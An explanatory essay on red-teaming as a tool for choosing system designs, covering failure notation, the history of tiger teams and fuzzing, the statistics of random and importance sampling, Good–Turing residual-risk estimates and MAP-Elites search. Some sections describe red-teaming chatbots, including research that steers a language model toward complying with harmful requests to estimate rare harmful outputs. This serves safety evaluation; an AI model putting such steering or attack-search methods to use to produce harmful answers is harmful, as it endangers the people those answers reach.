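# Red-teaming as a method for exploring the design of automated systems

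## What it means to look for a system's failures

Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people, software or both, for cases in which a system fails its own criteria. The system may be a computer network, a power grid, a self-driving car or a chatbot. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. The bank must first decide what kind of burglar to test against. A team with lockpicks and rope tests the doors and walls, while a team with personnel files tests whether a smooth talker can get an employee to open the vault. A bank that runs only the lockpick exercise learns very little about whether its employees can be manipulated, and may think it is safer than it is.

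Finding and fixing a fault is useful in itself, but a designer usually also wants to know which of the many possible versions of a system would work. Explaining how far a search for failures can inform that choice requires defining some terms.

### A car, a pedestrian and some notation

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Its software takes 0.5 s to react to an obstacle, and its brakes then slow it at 7 m/s². For speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

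$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which comes to 6.9 m of reacting plus 13.8 m of braking, or about 20.7 m. On a clear day the sensors detect a pedestrian from much farther off than that. In dark rain they manage only 18 m. The car covers 6.9 m before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 11.1 m, and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

The maker chooses some of these quantities, such as the car's maximum speed in rain or how faint a sensor signal the software will treat as an obstacle. A complete set of these choices is a design, *x*, and all the available designs make up the *design space*. The maker has no control over the light, the rain or where the pedestrian steps out. A complete set of these circumstances is a scenario, *y*, and all the scenarios make up the *scenario space*. The *criterion* for the test is a cost, *J(x, y)*, and the system fails if the cost is above a set threshold.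 For the car, a convenient cost is the stopping distance minus the detection distance, with the threshold at zero. The 50 km/h design in dark rain has a cost of 20.7 − 18 = 2.7 m, so it fails.

One repair is to have the car slow to 45 km/h whenever it is dark and raining. The stopping distance drops to about 17.4 m and the cost to −0.6 m, so the car stops just short of the pedestrian. Another repair is to make the sensors more sensitive, so that they detect the pedestrian at, say, 25 m, which also brings the cost below zero. But more sensitive sensors also react to spray and drifting plastic bags, and a car that brakes hard for no reason is liable to be hit from behind. Needless braking is a failure under a second criterion, with its own cost. A red team that tests only for collisions with pedestrians will rate the more sensitive design as an improvement with no drawbacks.

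The notation follows *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), which applies it to robots and power networks. In the paper's power-grid problem, *x* is the settings of the generators, *y* is the condition of the transmission lines, and a failure is any breach of the voltage or power limits. In its drone problem, *x* is the planned flight paths, *y* is the wind, and the swarm fails if its members lose radio contact with one another. The paper writes the cost as *J(S(x, y))*, where *S* is a simulator that computes the system's behaviour and *J* scores that behaviour; the shorter form combines the two steps. Notation varies in the engineering literature. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses *x* for the disturbances in the environment and counts a *low* cost as failure.

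A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause or mechanism. The car might hit someone in dark rain, in fog and against a low sun, and all three collisions could belong to one mode, in which the car drives too fast for the distance at which it can detect people. If the software detects a person pushing a bicycle 40 m away but classifies the pair as a parked object, that is a different mode, and slowing to 45 km/h will not fix it. Dawson and Fan use the phrase more loosely, for any single *y*.

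Finally, something has to decide whether a test case is a failure. Software testers call it the *oracle*. For the car it is a formula. Corso and colleagues give another formula from aviation: two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, which a program can check from the flight paths. Nobody has such a formula for harmful advice from a chatbot, so there the oracle is a written rule, a person or another model. CSET's review of 23 red-teaming resources found AI scorers in more than half of the tools that run tests, no tool with explicit provision for human scoring, and no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. (Who should set the standard in the first place is a further dispute.)

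### One design at a time

We can arrange the costs $J(x, y)$ in a table with a row for each design $x$ and a column for each scenario $y$. A red team searches the row for the existing system, looking for at least one scenario where the cost exceeds the threshold. This search is called *falsification*, and Corso and colleagues explicitly assume that the system and its environment stay fixed while only the disturbances vary. A designer needs to compare whole rows, summarizing each design's cost over all scenarios and then choosing the design with the best summary. That summary might be the worst case, $\max_y J(x, y)$, or the probability of failure in ordinary use.

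A failing case establishes the result for only one cell. Extending it to other rows requires some understanding of why the failure happened. The car is an unusually easy case because the stopping equation explains the failure. Setting the stopping distance to 18 m and solving for speed gives 45.9 km/h, so with the same reaction time and brakes, every slower design passes this scenario while every faster one fails. Most systems worth red-teaming have no such equation.

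The repaired design then needs its own search for failures. Suppose that the dark road is also slick, so the brakes can slow the car at only 6 m/s². The 45 km/h car now needs 19.3 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. To pass this scenario, it would have to slow to 43.2 km/h. A team testing the original design had little reason to try the slick road, since that design was already failing on a road with good grip. Dawson and Fan built their method around the problem that known failures are probably out of date once a designer has repaired them. Their algorithm therefore alternates between looking for designs that do well against the current set of failures and looking for new failures of the best design so far.

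A team can't reliably compare two designs by counting the failures it finds in each. If it finds twelve in one and three in the other, the second design may be better, or the team may have known the first one's weak points and spent its time there.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The practice is older than the phrase. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, calls the term "relatively new" and lists several forerunners.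 In one that bears directly on design, the US Naval War College played a series of war games between 1923 and 1935 that showed how aircraft carriers might act independently of battleships, and the results influenced which ships the Navy bought.

The Board's definition is broad enough to include simulated enemies, devil's advocates and even advisory boards, so long as an organisation sets them up to challenge its own plans. The narrower sense, a hunt for specific cases that break a stated rule, owes more to computing. In the 1960s, time-sharing put several users' programs and data in one machine's memory at once, and the US military wanted to know whether one user could read another's secrets. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount how "tiger teams" tried to get past the controls. By 1972, according to an Air Force panel, they had succeeded every time.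 Owners spent millions of dollars patching the holes, and later teams still got in. Roger Schell, the officer who commissioned the panel's study, pointed out that a system may survive only because the team isn't skilled or imaginative enough.

Doing this by hand was slow. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, called the techniques of the day "quite primitive" and asked for software to help. One simple tool grew out of an accident. On a stormy night, noise from rain in a phone line put stray characters into a researcher's commands, and the programs at the other end crashed. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, followed this up with an experiment. They wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities across several versions of UNIX.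 Depending on the version, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. The experiment used a deliberately crude oracle, which passed any program that ended normally, whether or not its output was right.

Fuzzing is now routine. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. In July 2026 Google connected OSS-Fuzz to an AI agent that writes a fix for a bug and checks that the fix stops the crash without breaking anything else.

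Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had a background in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Much of the work has since been automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as an attacking model, a target model and a judge model, which serves as the oracle. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds no coherent theoretical foundation for AI red-teaming, only a shared aim of *coverage*, meaning that the tests should reach as many as possible of the ways a system can do harm.

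Majumdar and colleagues make the sharper complaint that AI companies mostly test things they have already built. In the older tradition, a red team questioned a plan before it was carried out. In the terms used above, a team that arrives after the maker has settled on *x* can report on only one row of the table, and by then it is hard to change rows.

### Proofs, benchmarks and random tests

Schell's answer to the tiger teams was *formal verification*, which means proving that a system obeys a rule in every scenario that a mathematical model of it allows. A red team can never prove this about a given design. But such proofs were very hard to produce. A project to build a "Provably Secure Operating System" began in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification, but its 1980 report conceded that the initials might better stand for "potentially secure". MacKenzie and Pottinger attribute some of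 the difficulty to the field being new and its tools immature, and the tools can improve.

A deeper problem is that a proof covers only the model. The standard military model of the time forbade a program with access to top-secret files from writing to an unclassified one. Such a program could still leak secrets by reading an unclassified file on and off. While it reads, the operating system refuses everyone else's attempts to write to that file, and an accomplice without clearance can decode the pattern of refusals. No rule in the model forbids this. A proof that the 45 km/h car stops within 18 m has the same weakness, since it assumes the brakes deliver 7 m/s², which they may not do on a slick road. Red-teaming does not automatically avoid this problem. A red team with a real car might find the failure, but one with a simulator will find it only if the simulator includes slick roads.

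A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed method of scoring. It tests every design on the same scenarios, so it compares designs directly, which red-teaming does badly. But somebody has to choose those scenarios in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls red-teaming "dynamic and adversarial", in contrast to benchmarks, which have fixed inputs. A tester who adapts to each system will find failures that no fixed list contains, but each system then gets a different test. Fixed lists also work poorly for rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight evaluation suites and judged them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

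*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that, in practice, automated red-teaming can look a lot like benchmarking. It cites the AI developer Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. That division of labour seems sensible, as long as nobody mistakes testing for known failures for a search for new ones.

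*Random testing* draws scenarios at random, usually in proportion to how often testers expect them in use. The share of scenarios in which the system fails is then an estimate of how often it will fail in use. A red team's results don't support that estimate, because the team chooses scenarios where it expects failures. If a team tests the car fifty times, all in dark rain, and sees forty collisions, that doesn't mean the car has an 80% collision rate in regular use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs red-teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which measures how common they are in regular use.

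Fuzzing falls somewhere between the two, because its inputs are random but nothing like what users type. It can also miss many vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a single auditor found 29 new ones in December 2024 in GStreamer, a media framework that had been in the OSS-Fuzz programme for years.

Finding rare failures by blind sampling takes a great many draws. A cost function *J* can guide the search by showing how close each run came to failure. In dry daylight the car stops with tens of metres to spare, and in dark rain at 45 km/h it stops with only 0.6 m. Both runs pass, so a tester who records only passes and failures can't tell them apart. With *J* recorded as well, the tester would know to try a darker night or a wetter road next.

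## What probability theory says about searching for failures

### The price of random testing

Suppose that a system fails in a share $p$ of the situations it meets in use, and that a tester draws $n$ of those situations at random. If the draws are independent, the chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester needs a run of passes so long that a system with failure rate $p$ would manage it only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

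$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that comes to about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial does fail, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph, and any death would raise the required mileage. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional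 to its square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Comparisons require even more miles. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, and one that is 5% safer needs 215 billion. These figures treat the human death rate as known exactly, but a maker choosing between two versions of its own software knows neither rate. If one version matches human drivers and the other is 20% safer, each version needs about 26 billion miles by the same arithmetic.

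By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly RAND's minimum. The company says this is still too little for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It can draw a conclusion about serious injuries because they are more common. Its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, whereas human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58, based on Waymo's benchmark.

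Those miles come from many software releases, though, which Waymo pools because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a comparison. The result is good evidence that the company's cars have been safer than human drivers on average, but much weaker evidence about any one release. It also covers only surface streets, since Waymo has driven relatively little on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. The surface-street figures could not have revealed that problem, and even a figure that included freeways might not have shown it, because construction zones make up so few of the miles.

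### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Write $p(y)$ for the probability of scenario $y$ in use, and let $F(x,y)$ be 1 if design $x$ fails in that scenario and 0 if it passes. Falsification, as before, looks for any $y$ with $F(x,y)=1$. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing $y$ with the highest $p(y)$. *Failure probability estimation* adds up the probabilities of all the failing scenarios:

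$$P_{\text{fail}}(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,F(x,y)$$

If a delivery drone sometimes tips over when a gust catches it during landing, a single simulated landing in which it tips over is enough for falsification. The most likely failure probably involves a gust close to the mildest that can tip the drone, because mild gusts are more common than violent ones. One way to find that failure is to give the search a two-part cost function, which steers it towards any failure until it finds one, then towards more probable failures. To know the failure rate, which is the share of all landings in which the drone tips over, testers have to account for every failing scenario, including those they never thought of.

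Knowing the most likely failure helps a designer decide what to repair first, but choosing between designs requires the failure rate, which accounts for both the number of possible failures and how likely each one is. One drone may have a single fairly common failure, while another has thousands of rare ones that together cause more crashes.

### Getting a rate from a biased search

Random testing uses up most of its trials on scenarios that nobody is worried about. If gusts occur in 1% of landings, then 99 out of 100 random trials tell the tester nothing about gusts. Testers can instead draw scenarios from a distribution of their own, $q(y)$, in which gusts are common, and correct for this afterwards. *Importance sampling* does so by weighting each failure by how often its scenario occurs in use relative to how often it occurs in the tests:

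$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,F(x,y_i)$$

Suppose that the testers simulate 1,000 landings and make half of them gusty. The drone tips over in 60 of the 500 gusty landings and in none of the calm ones. Gusts occur in 1% of landings in use but 50% of landings in the tests, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 60 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0012, or 12 in every 10,000 landings. In this simple case, multiplying the 12% failure rate in gusty landings by the 1% of landings that are gusty gives the same answer, 0.12%.

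The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average if the testers repeated the exercise many times. A scenario turns up in the tests with probability $q(y)$, and multiplying by $p(y)/q(y)$ cancels the $q(y)$ and leaves $p(y)$. This works for any $q$ that gives at least some chance to every scenario in which the system might fail. It can also take far fewer tests than random testing, which would need about 53,000 landings to match the precision of these 1,000 if calm landings really never go wrong.

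But the testers don't know that calm landings never go wrong. By the 3/*p* rule, 500 calm landings without a failure only rule out a calm failure rate above 0.6%. Because calm landings are 99% of the total, they could still be causing five times as many crashes as the gusts. If one of the 500 had failed, it would have had a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 gusty failures, and the estimate would have jumped from 0.12% to 0.32%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. If a search rarely visits some of the failures that matter in use, its estimate will usually be too low, and will jump when one appears.

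Without the weights, the 60 failures are as misleading as the car's collisions in dark rain, because dividing them by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 6%, which is fifty times too high. Attack success rates for chatbots have the same weakness, since they depend on which attacks the testers chose to try. A human red team can't correct for this with weights, because nobody can specify the probability that a particular tester would think of a particular attack.

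The correction also requires $p(y)$. If gusts actually occur in 2% of landings, the drone's failure rate is twice the estimate, and no amount of simulation will reveal the error.

### Rare answers from language models

One part of this problem can be solved exactly for a language model. The model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. If we fix the prompt and treat the randomly drawn answer as the scenario, then $p$ is known.

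Even low failure rates matter when a system handles many queries. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will do so about once a day if it gets a million queries a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models 313 harmful questions, without trying to get round the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but after about 1,000 samples per question it had given harmful answers to more of the questions.

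Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which made the copy more likely to comply with harmful requests. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. They could also blend the copy with the original so that any answer the original might give remained possible. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

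It is harder to know how much to trust the smallest estimates. For one question, the method estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at five in a trillion. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 plain samples per question, too few to confirm a probability much below three in 10,000. Such a low estimate could mean that the model is very safe on that question, or that the unsafe copy rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give. The estimates also depend on which answers another model classified as harmful.

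To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They produced their biased copy by adjusting the model's weights, and tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples were enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs, on average. Those estimates are rough, but 128 plain samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The test events are much simpler than the ones people worry about, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database, and nobody has an independent figure for how often that will happen.

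Other methods don't use a biased copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's internal activations, because text comes in discrete pieces that are hard to adjust gradually.

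The failure rate for one prompt may be a poor predictor of the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of the harmful questions in 25 ways without changing its meaning. For a question about spreading xenophobia, one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers could use the estimates from 30% of the reworded questions to predict how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be, but all of these questions came from the same list. In actual use people type whatever they like, and no formula gives the probability of each prompt. That probability still has to be guessed, even though the chance $p$ of a harmful answer to a given prompt is exact.

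### Why new failures get more expensive

Importance sampling works well when testers already know roughly where a system fails. Discovering new kinds of failure takes separate effort, and much of the evidence about how much effort comes from fuzzing, where a program can generate tests for days and log every discovery.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, to learn what a tester gains by adding machines. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. On 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, the number of extra crashes and the amount of extra code reached both rose almost perfectly in line with the logarithm of the number of machines.

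The researchers estimated how quickly thousands of imagined computers would make each discovery by recording when it happened in their experiment and dividing that time by the number of machines. This assumes that machines can share work with no overhead. Real machines can't, so a new discovery takes even more computing power than the researchers estimated.

We would expect this pattern if failures vary enormously in how often a test triggers them. Suppose a program has ten types of failure that each turn up about once in a hundred tests, ten that turn up once in a thousand, ten that turn up once in 10,000, and so on. Every tenfold increase in testing then reveals about ten more types. Finding the same types again takes as many tests as before, and extra machines finish those tests sooner.

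This means a designer can rerun the old failing inputs after a repair with very little effort, but the fresh search that the repaired version needs takes a lot of effort at the start.

This partly helps defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It then runs the fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month should find at most five more. But this limit applies only to attackers who use the same fuzzer in the same way. The auditor who found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which had been fuzzed for years, used a different method and did not need millions of machines.

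### Estimating what is still undiscovered

A team that is finding fewer and fewer new failures will want to know how much is left. The standard tool dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes how they developed a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened before. If $n$ is the number of tests so far and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once, the chance that the next test shows a new type is approximately

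$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose that a team simulates 2,000 randomly chosen drone landings, of which 1,970 are safe. Of the 30 failures, 17 are tips in a gust, 8 are landings on the wrong pad, 2 happen because low sun hides the landing marker, and the other 3 are each unique. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next landing will be a new type of failure is 3/2,000 = 0.15%, or about one in 670. This is because if any one of the 2,000 landings had come last, its result would have been new only if no other landing had given the same result, which is true of just three. Three of the 30 failures were unique, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 10%.

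Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method to fuzzing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and treated each distinct path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery is almost useless as a substitute for this estimate, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 in seconds. At 24 hours it was only 31 seconds.

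Counting paths also works when the fuzzer finds no crashes. It never crashed libjpeg-turbo, even in a full week. If Böhme had counted only crashes, he would have had no types seen once, and the formula would have given an absurd risk of zero. But every input follows some path, so there is always something to count. Böhme classified each input by its path *and* whether it crashed, so any first crash would be a new species. The chance of a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a first crash, which software testers call the *residual risk*.

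The risk is per test, so even a tiny risk can matter over many tests. Böhme's fuzzer was producing about 60 million inputs every 12 hours. At a risk of eight in ten million per input, another 12 hours could reveal nearly 50 new paths, any of which might contain a crash.

How accurate is the estimate? *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)*, which applies it to facts that appear only once in a model's training data, quotes a general guarantee. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

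$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For the 2,000 drone landings and 95% confidence, this comes to about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.15%. A team would need more than 250,000 tests to reduce it to one point. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of types, and in practice the estimate is usually much more accurate. In Böhme's trials on six programs, the estimate became steadily more accurate as the fuzzer kept running. A small red-team exercise runs far fewer tests than a fuzzer, so its Good–Turing figure is best taken as a rough indication.

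The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its failures. If it divided the 17 gust failures by wind direction, some might each be the only failure of their type, and the estimate would go up even though the drone hadn't changed. A fuzzer can sort failures by code path automatically, but there is no equally obvious way to sort a chatbot's bad answers. Two false medical claims might be one type of failure or two, depending on whether they have the same cause, and testers usually don't know the cause.

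Some recent work has extended the idea to machine learning by counting situations, which avoids having to sort failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how likely a system is to meet a situation for which it has fewer than some minimum number of examples. Setting a minimum is sensible because one example is rarely enough to make a system reliable in a situation. But the estimate measures how well the data cover the system's use, and a system can also fail in familiar situations.

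### When the search learns from its finds

The formula assumes that tests are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Modern fuzzers are designed to break this assumption. They keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make later inputs. The probability of finding a particular error therefore goes up as the search proceeds, which *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls *adaptive bias*. The Good–Turing estimate averages over all the tests so far, including early ones from when the fuzzer had saved few inputs to alter, so it can be too low, particularly just before a breakthrough.

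Böhme's experiment on libjpeg-turbo gives an example, using a related forecast of how much code the fuzzer would reach. After 10 minutes the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%. The fuzzer then entered a new part of the program and reached 83.3%. Later forecasts, from one hour onwards, were within about a percentage point of the actual coverage.

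The estimated risk can also be too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. A single unusual input may reach twenty new pieces, which adds twenty to the number seen once even though only one test was surprising. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme propose an estimator that accounts for pieces of code that are reached together. They found that a tester who waited for the Good–Turing figure to fall below a set threshold would waste seven times more time than one who used their estimator. Its typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

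Human red teams adapt even more than fuzzers do. A tester who finds an attack that works will probably try many variations on it. The number of tests goes up, the same type of failure keeps recurring, and $f_1/n$ falls. The estimated remaining risk falls with it, even though the team has learned nothing about other failures. Automated searches can also settle on one failure in this way. One remedy is to set aside part of the budget for random tests and calculate the estimate from those alone.

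### What an empty search shows

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme replies that testing can show their absence with a certain probability. Both are right, but what that probability refers to depends on how the testers chose their tests.

If testers drew scenarios at random from ordinary use, 30,000 passes support the claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The claim does not cover an opponent who searches for failures. If the tests came from a fuzzer, the conclusion applies only to that fuzzer's inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. Real attackers may have either.

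There is no formula of this kind for a directed search, such as a week's work by a human red team. How much we learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the team was to find a failure if there was one. Suppose a designer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a serious flaw. If the team would find such a flaw 80% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

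A red team's failure to find flaws is hard to interpret without some idea of the team's success rate. One way to measure that rate is to have the same team or software test systems with known flaws. Böhme and Falk had 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, and some of these vulnerabilities take a fuzzer weeks to find. But a success rate measured on known flaws is probably too high for undiscovered ones, because somebody has already found the known flaws.

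## Simulation experiments that search for many different failures

A simulator can run a system through thousands of scenarios in an hour, and a program can use the results so far to choose the next scenario. The program's simplest goal is to find the scenario in which the system performs worst. In practice, this often leads to a failure of little use to a designer.

### The trouble with the worst case

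A robot arm can help a person pick up a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, while the robot works out which bottle they want and moves towards it. The worst possible user pushes the joystick in the wrong direction the whole time. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) point out in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* that a scenario like this is easy to find and unlikely to occur. It also gives a designer no reason to prefer one version of the robot to another, since every version will probably fail. A designer would learn more from knowing how unsteady the steering can be before the arm goes to the wrong bottle, or how far apart two bottles must be for the robot to tell which one the person wants.

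Similarly, a search for any collision in a driving test may return one that no design could have prevented. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) adds that even a search for the most likely failure doesn't necessarily explore the range of ways a car can fail.

*Quality-diversity search* is an attempt to cover that range. It looks for the worst failure in each of many different kinds of scenario.

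### How MAP-Elites works

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a robot arm of this kind in simulation with MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity algorithm. Each scenario in their main experiment had nine parameters. Four gave the positions of two bottles on a 25 by 20 cm patch of table. The simulated user steered toward the bottle in a straight line, and the other five parameters shifted five points along that line sideways by up to 5 cm each. They scored each scenario by the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, and counted a run that lasted 10 seconds as a failure.

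The algorithm works as follows:

1. The testers choose the *measures*, which are the features of a scenario that they want to vary. One measure here was the distance between the bottles, from 0 to 32 cm. Another was the user's *variation* from a straight line, $\sqrt{d_1^2 + \dots + d_5^2}$, where the $d$s are the five sideways shifts. It is 0 for a perfect user and about 11 cm for the most unsteady one.
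2. They divide the measures into cells. With 25 steps of distance and 100 of variation, there were 2,500 cells.
3. The algorithm runs some random scenarios, in this case 100, and puts each one in the cell that matches its measures. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the slower.
4. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the scenario and alters it slightly. A typical change here was 1 cm for a bottle and 5 mm for a point on the user's path.
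5. It runs the new scenario and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a faster run, the new scenario goes in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. Then it returns to step 4.

Suppose the algorithm alters a copy of a scenario in which the arm took 6 seconds, and the arm takes only 5 in the new version. A search for the single worst case would probably discard the new scenario. MAP-Elites keeps it if it belongs in an empty cell, and a further change may turn it into a 10-second failure that one change to the original could not have produced.

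In the notation used so far, the design $x$ stays fixed and the algorithm tries to maximise

$$\sum_i J(x, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the scenario in cell $i$ and an empty cell adds nothing. The sum goes up when the search fills a new cell and when it finds a worse scenario for an old one.

### Coverage on an equal budget

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser. CMA-ES draws a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those with the highest cost. They gave each method 10,000 simulated runs per search and repeated every search five times. In some searches they added a third bottle, and in others they replaced variation with "rationality", an estimate of how consistently the user moves towards the goal. The table shows the average share of cells that each method filled.

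| Measures | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and variation, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and variation, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |

A filled cell is not necessarily a failure, since even its worst run may be a quick success. The summed times give some indication of how bad the runs were. With two bottles and the variation measure, they were 11,216 seconds for MAP-Elites, 7,782 for random sampling and 7,422 for CMA-ES, or about 7.1, 6.4 and 7.6 seconds per filled cell. CMA-ES found slightly worse scenarios on average, but in a much smaller part of the map. This is reasonable for an optimiser, and CMA-ES may be the better choice for a team that needs only one bad failure.

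Random sampling's gaps may seem odd, since it draws every parameter evenly. But quantities calculated from those parameters can still be very uneven. For a user's variation to be below 1 cm, all five sideways shifts have to be small at once. The chance of this is the volume of a five-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 cm, divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube with sides of 10 cm:

$$\frac{8\pi^2/15}{10^5} \approx \frac{1}{19{,}000}$$

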